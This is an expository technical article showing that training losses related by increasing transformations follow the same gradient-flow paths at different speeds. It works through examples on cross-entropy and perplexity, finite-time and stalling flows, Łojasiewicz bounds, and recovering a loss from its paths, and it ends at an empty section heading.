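# Training objectives as equivalence classes under monotone transformation and time reparameterization

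## Loss functions, gradient flow and what it means for two objectives to be equivalent

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that measures how badly a model performs its task, and training is a search for model settings that lower this score. Two quite different formulas can produce the same search and differ only in the scale on which they measure its progress. So although a loss function is commonly called the model's objective, different loss functions do not necessarily represent different goals.

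Cross-entropy and perplexity are equivalent objectives. Both measure how well a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, predicts a given text. Practitioners treat them as interchangeable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by "perplexity (or, equivalently, cross-entropy loss)". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic, also treated perplexity as a way of expressing the loss.

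### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does this at every position in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of N words to which the model assigned probabilities p₁, …, p_N:

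cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(cross-entropy)

A perfect predictor, which gives every correct word a probability of 1, has a cross-entropy of 0 and a perplexity of 1. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses a toy language with three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, the same as a random choice among three options. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", its perplexity is 1.89. The cross-entropies are 1.10 for the first model and 0.64 for the second, so the second model does better on both measures. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and the exponential function is increasing, so the two measures always rank models in the same order if the text and vocabulary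 are the same.

The gaps between models differ in size depending on whether they are measured in perplexity or cross-entropy. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The unigram model ignores the preceding words, the bigram model uses the last one, and the trigram model uses the last two. Jurafsky and Martin reported the perplexities, and the cross-entropies are the logarithms of those values.

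| Model | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 962 | 6.87 |
| Bigram | 170 | 5.14 |
| Trigram | 109 | 4.69 |

The first improvement is about thirteen times the second in perplexity (792 against 61), but only about four times the second in cross-entropy (1.73 against 0.44). The ranking of the models doesn't determine which ratio is right, though the intended use can give a reason to prefer one. Someone who wants to compress the text, for example, has a reason to prefer cross-entropy, since it gives the average length of the compressed text per word. Programmers also work with logarithms because the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

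Published claims about AI progress also depend on whether loss is measured as cross-entropy or perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied the log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy) of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the same two fitted lines are converted to perplexity, the ratio of the average rates from late 2022 to November 2026 is about 6.5. The difference is small because the exponential is almost straight over the roughly 0.2 units of cross-entropy that the lines cover, whereas the *Wall Street Journal* models cover more than two units.

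### Parameters, gradients and gradient descent

So far we have used the two measures only to score finished models. To see how a loss affects training, we need to look at the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Large language models have billions of parameters, but two are enough to show how this works.

Consider a model that predicts a number y from a number x by the formula wx + b. Its parameters are w and b, and the symbol θ stands for the pair. Suppose there are two training examples: y = 1 when x = −2, and y = 5 when x = 2. For the loss, take half the average squared error. After some algebra this comes to

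L(w, b) = 2(w − 1)² + ½(b − 3)²

The loss is zero at w = 1, b = 3, where the line passes through both examples. Everywhere else it is positive.

The gradient of L, written ∇L, lists the rate at which L changes with each parameter. Here it is (4(w − 1), b − 3). It points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so the opposite direction is the direction of steepest descent. At the starting point w = 0, b = 0, the loss is 6.5 and the gradient is (−4, −3), so a small increase in either parameter reduces the loss.

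Gradient descent repeats one simple step:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. With η = 0.1, the first step moves from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.3), and the loss drops from 6.5 to about 4.4.

### Gradient flow as the limit of small steps

Now let the learning rate shrink and take correspondingly more steps, so that the number of steps multiplied by η stays equal to a chosen time t. In the limit, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out, the jumps merge into a continuous motion with velocity minus the gradient:

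dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

This is gradient flow. For the two-parameter model starting from (0, 0), the exact solution is w = 1 − e^(−4t) and b = 3(1 − e^(−t)). The table compares it with gradient descent at time t = 0.1.

| Method | Steps | w | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 1 | 0.4000 | 0.3000 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 10 | 0.3352 | 0.2869 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.001 | 100 | 0.3302 | 0.2856 |
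| Gradient flow | (continuous) | 0.3297 | 0.2855 |

Gradient descent is the Euler scheme, the simplest numerical method for following a differential equation. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites the classical result that, for a reasonably smooth loss, the scheme's error over a fixed stretch of time is proportional to the step size, so each tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces the error roughly tenfold.

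Gradient flow is an idealization of gradient descent with small steps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against mistaking it for a separate principle of training. The idealization is useful because calculus applies to it directly. Differentiating the loss L along the flow shows that it changes at a rate of −‖∇L‖², so it can never rise. Gradient descent guarantees this only if the steps are short enough.

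### Paths, level sets and critical points

The solution for w and b gives both a path and its timing, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing the two. The path is the ordered set of points that the parameters pass through, regardless of when they reach them. In the example, eliminating t from the two formulas gives the path as the curve w = 1 − (1 − b/3)⁴, running from (0, 0) towards (1, 3). The timed path is the path together with the time at which the parameters reach each point. At t = 1, for example, they are at about (0.98, 1.90), with w almost at its final value and b still well short.

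A time reparameterization changes when the parameters reach each point on their path, but not the points or their order. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant a has only this effect. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) gives a short derivation showing that the parameters at time t under the new loss are where they would have been at time a·t under the old one. In the example, doubling the loss makes the parameters reach (0.98, 1.90) at t = ½ instead of t = 1.

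*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that multiplying the velocity of gradient flow by any positive factor, even one that varies during the run, keeps the parameters on the same path. But if the factor shrinks so quickly that its integral over all time is finite, the parameters cover only the first part of that path.

A level set is the set of all parameter settings at which L has a given value, like a contour line on a map. In the example, the level sets are ellipses centred on (1, 3), and the ellipse for L = 6.5 passes through the starting point. The gradient is perpendicular to the level set, so gradient flow crosses each level set at a right angle. A critical point is a setting at which the gradient is zero, so parameters that start there stay there. The example has only one critical point, the minimum at (1, 3), but the loss of a large network can have many,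 including saddle points, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

### Rules for counting two formulas as the same

An increasing transformation replaces the loss L with f(L), where f is a strictly increasing function. For convenience, we also require f to be smooth and have a positive derivative everywhere. The exponential meets both conditions. The cube, f(x) = x³, is strictly increasing, but its derivative is zero at x = 0, so it fails the derivative condition for any loss that can reach zero.

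Taking the exponential of the two-parameter loss changes the label on each ellipse but not its position, so the contour marked 6.5 is now marked 665. The critical point does not move. The direction of steepest descent at each point also stays the same, so gradient flow on e^L follows the same path as gradient flow on L, at a different speed.

A positive affine transformation is more restrictive. It replaces a function u by au + b, where a and b are constants and a is greater than zero. Changing the unit of cross-entropy is an example. Raschka uses natural logarithms, while Jurafsky and Martin define cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2, which gives an answer in bits. To convert to bits, one multiplies by about 1.44. All the *Wall Street Journal* figures for cross-entropy then change, but the first improvement is still about four times the second. Positive affine transformations always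 preserve such ratios of differences, and increasing transformations in general do not. (In economics, expected-utility theory fixes a person's utility function up to a positive affine transformation.)

Either rule sorts loss functions into equivalence classes, each containing all the functions that count as the same objective under that rule. This requires that every function be equivalent to itself, that equivalence hold in both directions, and that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Increasing transformations meet these requirements because leaving L unchanged is one of them, each can be undone by another (as the logarithm undoes the exponential), and applying two in succession gives another increasing transformation. The same is true of positive affine transformations. Cross-entropy in bits and cross-entropy in natural units belong to the same class under both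 rules, whereas perplexity joins them only under the broader one.

### What has to stay the same

If many formulas give the same training path, some features of a formula may belong to the notation rather than the objective. The position of the minimum at (1, 3) surely belongs to the objective, while the label 6.5 on a contour seems to be notation. It is less clear which category includes the steepness of a slope, the ratio between two improvements, or the height of a ridge separating two valleys.

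Whether two objectives are equivalent depends on what has to stay the same. If only the end point matters, the loss ½(w − 1)² + ½(b − 3)² is equivalent to L, because gradient flow on either one ends at (1, 3) from any start. If the path matters, they are not equivalent, because the new loss has circular level sets and its path from (0, 0) is a straight line, unlike that of L. The exponential of L gives the same path as L but follows it at a different speed. Adding a constant to L preserves both the path and its timing, since the gradient doesn't change. Equivalence could also require the same response to noise. Doubling the loss only changes the speed of the flow when there is no noise, but if small random kicks of a fixed strength disturb the flow, the parameters scatter around the minimum, and doubling the loss keeps them closer to it.

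The paths agree exactly under gradient flow, but no one trains a large network that way. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method in practice, estimates the gradient at each step from one example or a small batch, and accelerated variants also use gradients from earlier steps. Even with exact gradients and no acceleration, finite steps make the path depart from gradient flow. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) notes that gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a slightly modified loss more closely than that of the original loss.

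These corrections are not small in practice, according to *Stochastic learning flow* (2026). The learning rate and batch size change which solution training finds and how well it performs on new data. Networks under gradient descent typically operate where the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how steeply it curves) is close to 2. In the two-parameter example the sharpness is 4, so the corresponding learning rate is 0.5. At that rate, w starts at 0 and alternates between 0 and 2 forever, while gradient flow takes it smoothly to 1. Doubling the loss only halves the time under gradient flow, but at this learning rate it would send w further from the minimum at every step.

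## Why an increasing function of the loss gives the same path at a different speed

The result for the exponential of the loss also holds for every increasing transformation f, because the chain rule multiplies every component of the gradient by the same positive number. Training therefore follows the same path at a different speed, and reparameterizing time removes the difference in speed.

### The derivation

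Let f be smooth with a positive derivative. For a single parameter θᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂f(L)/∂θᵢ = f′(L) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

The factor f′(L) depends on the current value of the loss but not on i, so it multiplies the whole gradient:

∇f(L) = f′(L) ∇L

Now start two runs from the same point. Write θ(t) for the position at time t under L, and z(s) for the position at time s under f(L):

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

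dz/ds = −f′(L(z)) ∇L(z)

Define a new clock for the second run by adding up the factor along the way:

τ(s) = ∫₀ˢ f′(L(z(r))) dr

Since f′ is positive, τ rises whenever s does. Each reading of τ therefore picks out exactly one moment of the second run, and τ can replace s as the measure of time. The new clock ticks at the rate dτ/ds = f′(L(z)), so

dz/dτ = (dz/ds) / (dτ/ds) = −∇L(z)

This is the same equation that θ satisfies, with the same starting point. If the gradient of L is locally Lipschitz (within any bounded region, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved), the equation has only one solution from each starting point. Hence z(s) = θ(τ(s)), so training on f(L) for time s gives the same parameters as training on L for time τ(s).

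For calculating arrival times, the same relation is more useful in reverse. If the flow on L reaches a point at time t, the flow on f(L) reaches it at time

s = ∫₀ᵗ dr / f′(L(θ(r)))

The factor f′(L) acts like a learning rate, so replacing L by f(L) is equivalent to keeping L and using a learning-rate schedule that depends on the current loss. Such a factor only rescales time, and *When Does Learning Renormalize?* treats a schedule η(t) this way by measuring time as the integral of η.

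### Constants, factors and general transformations

As before, adding a constant to the loss gives τ = s, and multiplying it by a positive constant a gives τ = as, which changes the speed by the same factor in every run. A negative factor would reverse the direction of travel along the path. Switching from minimizing to maximizing reverses it again, so minimizing log L and maximizing −log L are the same procedure.

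For any other f, the speed-up varies with the level of the loss, so two runs that pass through different levels need different time conversions. Events in the two runs that happen at the same time under L may happen at different times under f(L), as the following example shows.

### One path at five speeds

The loss L = ½(x² + 4y²) has gradient (x, 4y), so gradient flow starting at (1, 1) is x = e^(−t), y = e^(−4t). Eliminating t gives the path y = x⁴. The flow reaches x = 0.1 at t = ln 10, about 2.30.

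To find the arrival times under other functions, use x instead of t to mark progress. Along the path L = ½(x² + 4x⁸), and a small step in t corresponds to a step of −dx/x. For L², f′(L) = 2L, and the arrival time is

s = ∫ dx / (x³ + 4x⁹), from 0.1 to 1, which is about 49.0

For log L, f′(L) = 1/L, and the time is

s = ½ ∫ (x + 4x⁷) dx, from 0.1 to 1, which is about 0.50

The table adds two more functions and shows the factor f′(L) at the start, where L = 2.5, and at x = 0.1, where L is about 0.005.

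| Loss used | Factor at start | Factor at x = 0.1 | Time to x = 0.5 | Time to x = 0.1 | Time to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | never arrives |
| 2L | 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | never arrives |
| L² | 5 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 49.0 | never arrives |
| √L | 0.32 | 7.1 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| log L | 0.40 | 200 | 0.44 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

The flow on L² starts five times as fast as the flow on L, but by x = 0.1 it is a hundred times slower. It spends nearly all of its 49 time units after x = 0.5. The flow on log L starts slowly and speeds up without limit.

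A second run starts from (1, 0). Under L it reaches x = 0.1 at time 2.30, the same time as the first run. Under log L it takes 0.25 time units, while the first run takes 0.50. Under L² it arrives slightly later than the first run, at time 49.5.

### Flows that stall

The derivation required f′ to be positive. The function f(u) = (u − 1)³ is strictly increasing, but its derivative 3(u − 1)² is zero at u = 1. In the example, f(L) orders all parameter settings as L does and has the same level sets and the same minimum. But the flow on f(L) from (1, 1) never reaches that minimum, because the gradient of f(L) is zero wherever L = 1.

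Every point of the ellipse L = 1 is a critical point of f(L), although none is a critical point of L. The path crosses this ellipse at about (0.86, 0.56). The flow on L gets there at time 0.145, but the flow on f(L) only approaches it, ever more slowly, and after 100 time units the loss is still about 1.0006. The new clock τ therefore never passes 0.145, and the flow on f(L) never covers the rest of the path. A run that starts inside the ellipse still goes to the minimum.

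A smooth f stalls the flow in this way at any level where f′ is zero, unless the path ends at that level. For instance, the derivative of L² is zero at L = 0, which delays the approach to the minimum but doesn't cut off any of the path. Conversely, if f′ is positive at every level above the final one, the flow on f(L) reaches every intermediate point in a finite time. So a function can preserve the ranking of all parameter settings and still fail to preserve the path, and the condition on the derivative rules this out.

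### Flows that arrive in finite time

If f′ grows without bound near the minimum, the parameters can reach it in finite time. Under L, they slow down as the gradient shrinks and never arrive. Under √L, the factor 1/(2√L) grows about as fast as the gradient of L shrinks, so in the example the speed settles at about 0.71 and the parameters reach the minimum at time 1.71. The function √L has a sharp point there, like the tip of a cone, so its gradient is undefined and the equation applies only until the parameters arrive.

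Zhou, Li and Nagahara (2026), in *Finite-Time Optimization via Scaled Gradient-Momentum Flows*, use a standard criterion for this behaviour. Suppose that a quantity V is zero at the minimum and positive elsewhere, and that it falls at a rate of at least cVᵃ, with c positive and a strictly between 0 and 1. Then V reaches zero no later than

V₀^(1−a) / (c(1 − a))

where V₀ is its starting value. In the example, the squared length of the gradient, x² + 16y², is at least 2L. Under √L the loss therefore falls at a rate of at least √L, so c = 1 and a = ½. The criterion guarantees arrival by time 2√2.5, or 3.16, a safe but loose bound on the true 1.71.

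Whether a given f makes the flow reach the minimum in finite time depends on how flat the loss is near that minimum. For the one-parameter loss x⁴, taking the square root gives x², and the flow on x² still takes infinitely long. Taking the fourth root gives |x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero, so the flow moves at constant speed and arrives in finite time. The general condition is gradient dominance, a lower bound on the size of the gradient in terms of how far the loss is above its minimum. *On The Convergence of Euler Discretization of Finite-Time Convergent Gradient Flows* (2020) restates a theorem by Romero and Benosman that if a loss is gradient-dominated near a strict local minimum, suitably rescaled gradient flows starting nearby reach that minimum in finite time. Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to flows with momentum by multiplying the equations for position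 and velocity by the same factor. They point out that this changes the magnitude of the motion but not its direction, so the scaled flow keeps the stability of the original.

### What transfers from one clock to another

None of these arguments requires the factor to come from a function of the loss. Any positive factor keeps the flow on its path, as *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* proves. The precise statement, which its author Devender Singh calls a transfer theorem, covers flows of the form

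dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) / a(t)

where a(t) is positive and 1/a has a finite integral over every finite stretch of time. The factor may depend on the whole history of the run, but it has to be the same for all parameters. The proof is the one given above, with 1/a in place of f′(L). If the integral of 1/a over all time is infinite, the scaled flow also converges to the same limit whenever gradient flow converges. The integral is infinite, for example, if a never exceeds some fixed bound.

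The theorem also covers dividing the gradient by its length, which makes the parameters move at a constant speed of 1. In the example, they then reach the minimum at time 1.60, which is the length of the path. No function of L alone has this effect, because the length of the gradient varies around each ellipse. Determining which factors correspond to some f is part of the converse problem of recovering the loss from its flow.

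According to Singh, conclusions about the path or its limit still hold when only the speed changes, but conclusions that depend on time, such as convergence rates, do not transfer. Conservation laws transfer because they describe the path. For example, if a loss depends on two parameters u and v only through their product uv, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant at any speed, provided that the same factor scales the speed of both parameters. Singh also applies the theorem to gradient flow's preference for low-rank solutions when a model multiplies two matrices, since this preference concerns where the path leads.

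In the quadratic example, replacing L with an increasing function of L changes the convergence rate. Close to the minimum, the loss at time t is about ½e^(−2t) under the flow on L and about 1/(4t) under the flow on L². Under the flow on √L, it is exactly zero from time 1.71. The flow on L takes 4.6 time units to reach x = 0.01, while the flow on L² takes about 5,000 and the flow on √L takes only 1.70. A statement such as "this objective converges exponentially fast" therefore describes the chosen formula as well as the path.

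Some stopping rules depend only on the path of the flow, while others also depend on its speed. Stopping when L first falls below 0.1 selects the same parameters under every admissible f, as long as the threshold for f(L) is f(0.1). Stopping at time 1 selects different parameters, because the flow on L is then at x = 0.37, the flow on L² is at 0.51, and the flow on log L has already reached the minimum.

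In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) study linear models whose coefficients β are built from a larger set of parameters. In a two-layer linear network, for example, β is a matrix of weights times a vector of weights. They ask how β moves when the underlying parameters follow gradient flow, and whether that motion is a mirror flow, a variant of gradient flow in which the second derivatives of an auxiliary function F reshape the gradient before each infinitesimal step. For the two-layer network, no F describes the motion exactly. But with an extra positive factor G(β), equal to the square root of the length of β, F = ⅔‖β‖^(3/2) works for suitably balanced starting weights. Since G is a single positive number at each point away from zero, it changes only the speed along the mirror-flow path.

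Vega and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss, the loss after time t exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by t. The constant contains a lower bound on G, so the guarantee depends on how time is parameterized. If the loss is a convex function of linear predictions and its minimizers form a flat set (a line or plane, for instance), the flow ends at the minimizer closest to the start, as measured by F, regardless of G. They give the explicit change of time but analyse the warped flow directly, because the conversion did not seem to make their problem easier.

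### A logarithm in a proof about margins

Other proofs rely mainly on the change of formula. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) study which classifier training selects when many classify every training example correctly. Their networks sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Multiplying the network's output by the correct label gives a score that is positive if the answer is right, and larger if the network is more confident. The margin is the smallest of these scores over the training examples.

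With scores u₁, …, u_n and the exponential loss, the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training set, is

R = (e^(−u₁) + … + e^(−u_n)) / n

Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the risk R by enlarging its weights. The weights grow without bound, and both R and its gradient tend to zero. Chizat and Bach maximize −log R instead of minimizing R. They note that the continuous-time dynamics are the same up to a time reparameterization.

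The new objective, −log R, is a smoothed version of the margin and always lies between the margin and the margin plus log n. Suppose three examples have scores of 10, 12 and 15. The risk R is 0.000017, which is hard to interpret, while −log R is 10.97, close to the margin of 10. The gradient of −log R is a weighted average of the gradients of the scores. Here the example with the lowest score receives 88% of the weight, so training works mainly on that example. The flow on R uses the same relative weights, but they are harder to see because the whole gradient is multiplied by R, which is tiny.

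Chizat and Bach's main theorem is about infinitely wide networks. They assume that the relevant quantities converge, and show that the direction of the weights then tends to one that maximizes the margin among all functions of a given size, as measured by a particular norm suited to two-layer networks. This result describes where the path leads, so it also holds for the original risk. Changing the objective preserves the whole path because R is positive at every finite setting of the weights.

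The theorem gives no running time, and reparameterizing time could not have supplied one. Chizat and Bach obtain rates only in simpler settings, using a separate argument about optimization with discrete steps. If the direction of each neuron is fixed and only its magnitude changes, the best margin found in t steps comes within order log(t)/√t of the optimum. If only the output layer learns, the gap is of order 1/√t. Both rates are for steps on the logarithm of the risk, log R. At a given learning rate, a step on log R is 1/R times as long as the corresponding step on R, or about 58,000 times as long in the three-example case, so ordinary steps on R cannot be expected to achieve the same rates.

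Gronich and Vardi (2026) still use a transformed loss in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They define a "soft" margin from log(1/L), adjusted for the size of the parameters, to analyse two optimizers that do not follow gradient flow's path.

### Choosing f to bound the length of a path

Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz theory, named after the mathematicians Krzysztof Kurdyka and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, goes a step further and chooses the transformation to suit the loss. Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz inequalities and applications*, state its central inequality for a loss whose critical value, such as its minimum, is 0. It requires an increasing function φ, with φ(0) = 0 and a positive derivative above zero, such that

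‖∇φ(L)‖ ≥ 1

at all nearby points where L is positive. The gradient of L itself may shrink to nothing near the critical point. The transformed loss has to keep a slope of at least 1 all the way down.

Such a φ limits how far the parameters can travel. Along gradient flow on L, φ(L) falls at the rate φ′(L)‖∇L‖². This is the slope of φ(L) multiplied by ‖∇L‖, and ‖∇L‖ is the speed of the parameters. Since the slope is at least 1, φ(L) falls at least as fast as the parameters cover distance. Adding up over the run gives

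length of path ≤ φ(L at the start) − φ(L at the end)

In the quadratic example, φ(u) = √(2u) satisfies the inequality, and the bound on the path's length is √5, or 2.24. The actual length is 1.60. Because the length is finite, the parameters must converge to a single point, which a falling loss alone does not guarantee.

Josz (2023), in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures*, proves a version of this bound by explicitly reparameterizing time, which turns the flow on L into the flow on the transformed loss φ(L). The speed in the new time is at least 1, so the new running time T cannot exceed the length of the path. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length is at most T times the total drop in φ(L), so neither T nor the length can exceed the drop. In the example, T is 1.21, the length is 1.60 and the drop is 2.24. The length depends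 only on the path, so the bound on it holds under any time parameterization. Josz also gives a bound for paths that pass near several critical values, such as those of successive saddle points, which depends on the number of critical values.

The freedom to choose φ matters because no single family of functions works for every loss. Łojasiewicz's inequality corresponds to choosing a power of the loss, and it holds for all analytic functions, those that agree with a power series around each point. It fails for e^(−1/x²), because the slope of every positive power of this function approaches zero at x = 0. But φ(u) = 1/√(−ln u) turns the function into |x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 away from x = 0. Kurdyka proved that a suitable φ exists for a much larger class, the functions definable in an o-minimal structure (a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation). Josz remarks that this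 class seems to contain all the objectives used in practice, including those of deep neural networks.

A suitable φ does not always exist. Bolte and colleagues construct a convex function of two variables, with continuous second derivatives, for which no φ works even though its gradient paths have uniformly bounded lengths. They also show that, under mild compactness conditions, the inequality holds exactly when the lengths of all piecewise gradient curves have a common bound. Such a curve follows gradient flow for a while, jumps to another point where the function is no higher, and continues from there.

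## How much of the loss can be recovered from paths and speeds

Suppose that someone can observe the path of gradient flow from every starting point but does not know the formula for the loss. Any increasing transformation of the true loss would fit these observations equally well. The converse question is whether every loss that fits them is an increasing transformation of the true one.

If every level set of the loss is in one piece, only monotone transformations of that loss produce the same paths. A loss with separate basins has some level sets in several pieces, so other losses can also produce the same paths, including some that change which basin is deeper.

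### Parallel gradients

Let L and M be two losses with the same paths. At any point where neither gradient is zero, both flows leave in the same direction, so

∇M = λ∇L

for some positive λ, which may vary from point to point. Now move along a level set of L instead of downhill. This movement is perpendicular to ∇L and therefore also to ∇M, so M stays constant too. Near a point that is not critical, the level sets of L lie next to each other like the pages of a book, and each value of L belongs to only one page. The value of L then determines the value of M, which means that M = f(L) in that neighbourhood. Since both losses fall in the same direction, f is increasing, and differentiating gives λ = f′(L).

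This also shows that a change of speed λ corresponds to an increasing transformation only if λ is constant along each connected piece of a level set. Dividing the gradient by its length fails this test for the earlier loss ½(x² + 4y²), so the constant-speed flow follows the paths of that loss but is not the ordinary gradient flow of any loss. Such a factor can, however, be absorbed into the way distance is measured. *Dynamical renormalization and universality in classical multifield cosmological models* (Lazaroiu, 2022) proves that multiplying the metric by a positive function changes only how fast the gradient flow moves along its paths.

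### From directions to level sets

Hosoya (2026), in *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem*, proves a local and a global version of the converse. The starting point is a field d that assigns a direction to every point, is never zero and is locally Lipschitz. The problem is to find functions whose gradients lie along it:

∇L = λd

Here λ is never zero but may be negative. According to Hosoya's Proposition 2, two functions that solve this problem around the same point are monotone transforms of each other in some neighbourhood of that point. The transform is increasing if their gradients point the same way, as they do for two losses with the same paths.

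The proof treats a level set as a surface whose height depends on the other coordinates. The surface is perpendicular to d, so if the last component dₙ is not zero, its slope in direction i must be −dᵢ/dₙ. These slopes form a differential equation with only one solution through each point, so both functions have the same level surfaces. Comparing their values along one vertical line then gives f.

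Corollary 1 extends the local result to a whole region, provided that the region and every level set of L and M are connected. By the local result, M does not change along a level set of L. Since each level set is connected, M has the same value at all of its points. The value of L therefore determines the value of M everywhere in the region.

The loss ½(x² + 4y²) meets these conditions once we remove the origin, where its gradient is zero. The rest of the plane is connected, and each level set is a single ellipse. Every loss with the same paths is therefore an increasing function of this one.

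With a single parameter, the level sets of a loss are usually not connected. For example, x² equals 1 only at the two separate points x = 1 and x = −1. Every run on x² or eˣ − x − 1 goes straight to zero, so the two losses have the same paths. But eˣ − x − 1 is about 0.72 at x = 1 and 0.37 at x = −1, so it is not a function of x².

Even when the converse holds, the paths do not determine whether a loss is convex (whether its graph lies on or below the line segment joining any two of its points). The loss L = ½(x² + 4y²) is convex, but 1 − e^(−L) has the same paths and is not convex, because it flattens out far from the minimum. Hosoya points out that every increasing transformation preserves a weaker property, quasi-convexity, which requires only that the settings with a loss at or below any given level form a convex set. For some direction fields, every solution is quasi-convex but none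 is convex.

### The same problem in economics

Recovering a consumer's utility function from purchases is mathematically the same problem. A utility function assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods the consumer prefers. Economists call this work *integrability theory*, and *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) dates its beginning to Antonelli in 1886.

*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) starts from the exchange rates between goods that a consumer considers fair. These rates give the direction in which utility rises fastest, but not how fast it rises. They come from a utility function exactly when they satisfy Ville's axiom, which rules out any closed loop of small trades in which the consumer sees every trade as an improvement. Ensuring that the consumer stops trading at the bundle with the highest utility requires a second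 axiom.

Ville's axiom matters because not every field of directions gives the gradient directions of a function. Take the field (−y, x, 1) in three dimensions. An anticlockwise path around the unit circle at constant height always moves partly in the direction of the field. A function with these gradient directions would therefore increase all the way around the circle, which is impossible because the path ends where it started. With only two goods, Ville's axiom always holds. With three or more, the fields that satisfy it are nowhere dense, so it is a very strong requirement.

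When a utility function exists, its values along one ray of bundles are enough to determine it. For instance, one can choose a reference bundle and set the utility of *a* times that bundle equal to *a*. This picks one formula from the class of increasing transformations, much as choosing *f* does for a loss.

Consumer theory also avoids the problem of disconnected level sets. Hosoya proves in the 2026 paper that if no component of the direction field is negative (no good is harmful) and each coordinate ranges over the same open interval, every level set is connected. A training loss has no such guarantee, since increasing a parameter may raise the loss at some points and lower it at others.

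### Two basins with unknown depths

Consider the loss

L = (x² − 1)² + y²

The loss L has two minima, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), where L = 0, and a saddle point at (0, 0), where L = 1. Above level 1, each level set is a single closed curve. At level 1, it is a figure eight that crosses itself at the saddle. Between levels 0 and 1, it consists of two ovals, one in each basin.

Now define a second loss M. In the right-hand basin, where x > 0 and L < 1, let

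M = 1 − g(1 − L), with g(u) = u + u³

Everywhere else, let M = L. On the basin's boundary, u = 0, so the two formulas and their first and second derivatives agree there. Inside the basin, the gradient of M is the gradient of L multiplied by 1 + 3(1 − L)², which is positive. Every path is therefore the same under both losses. But M is −1 at the right-hand minimum, where u = 1 and g(u) = 2, and remains 0 at the left-hand minimum.

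The paths of L and M are identical even though L has two equally good minima and M has one that is clearly better. The ranking of other settings also changes: (1.2, 0) is worse than the left-hand minimum under L, where its value is 0.19, but better under M, where its value is −0.33. No single function f turns L into M, because the two minima have the same value under L and different values under M. One could also deepen the left-hand basin instead of the right-hand one.

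The paths still determine part of the ordering of loss values. A path leads from near the saddle to each minimum, and the loss falls along it, so every loss with these paths is higher at the saddle than at either minimum. But no downhill path leads from one minimum to the other, and the level sets around one don't join those around the other, so the paths don't determine how the losses at the two minima compare.

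The problem can occur even without critical points. The function (x² − 1)eʸ has none in the plane, but each of its positive levels consists of two separate curves, one with x > 1 and one with x < −1. We can transform the function on one side and leave it unchanged on the other, as in the two-basin example.

Replacing u³ by e^(1−1/u) in g makes all the derivatives match at the boundary and leaves the right-hand minimum at −1, but this cannot happen with an analytic loss. Above level 1, a single function f relates an analytic loss to L, and the power series of f at level 1 determines the loss in both basins. So if two analytic losses have exactly the same paths and one has equal minima, the other does too. This is little help if the observations contain any error, because a polynomial can match M and its gradient arbitrarily closely over any bounded region. The polynomial's paths over any fixed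 time would be almost the same as those of L, and its right-hand minimum would still be close to −1.

### Adding the time

The timing shows the difference between the two basins. A run from (0.5, 0) reaches x = 0.9 at time 0.32 under L and at time 0.12 under M. The mirror-image run from (−0.5, 0) takes 0.32 under both losses.

A timed path gives the velocity at each of its points, and under gradient flow the velocity is minus the gradient. Timed paths from every starting point therefore give the gradient everywhere. Integrating the gradient along any route between two points gives the difference in loss between them, so on a connected region the timed paths determine the loss up to an additive constant.

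Along a run, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed, so integrating the squared speed over time gives the total drop in loss. For ½(x² + 4y²) and a start at (1, 1), the squared speed is e^(−2t) + 16e^(−8t). Its integral over all time is ½ + 2 = 2.5, which equals the loss at the start. For M, the squared speed integrates to about 1 along a run that starts just to the left of the saddle and about 2 along one that starts just to the right, so the right-hand basin is about twice as deep.

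This assumes the observer knows the learning rate. Doubling the loss and halving the learning rate gives the same timed paths, so if the learning rate is unknown, timed paths determine the loss only up to a positive affine transformation.

### Speeds without directions

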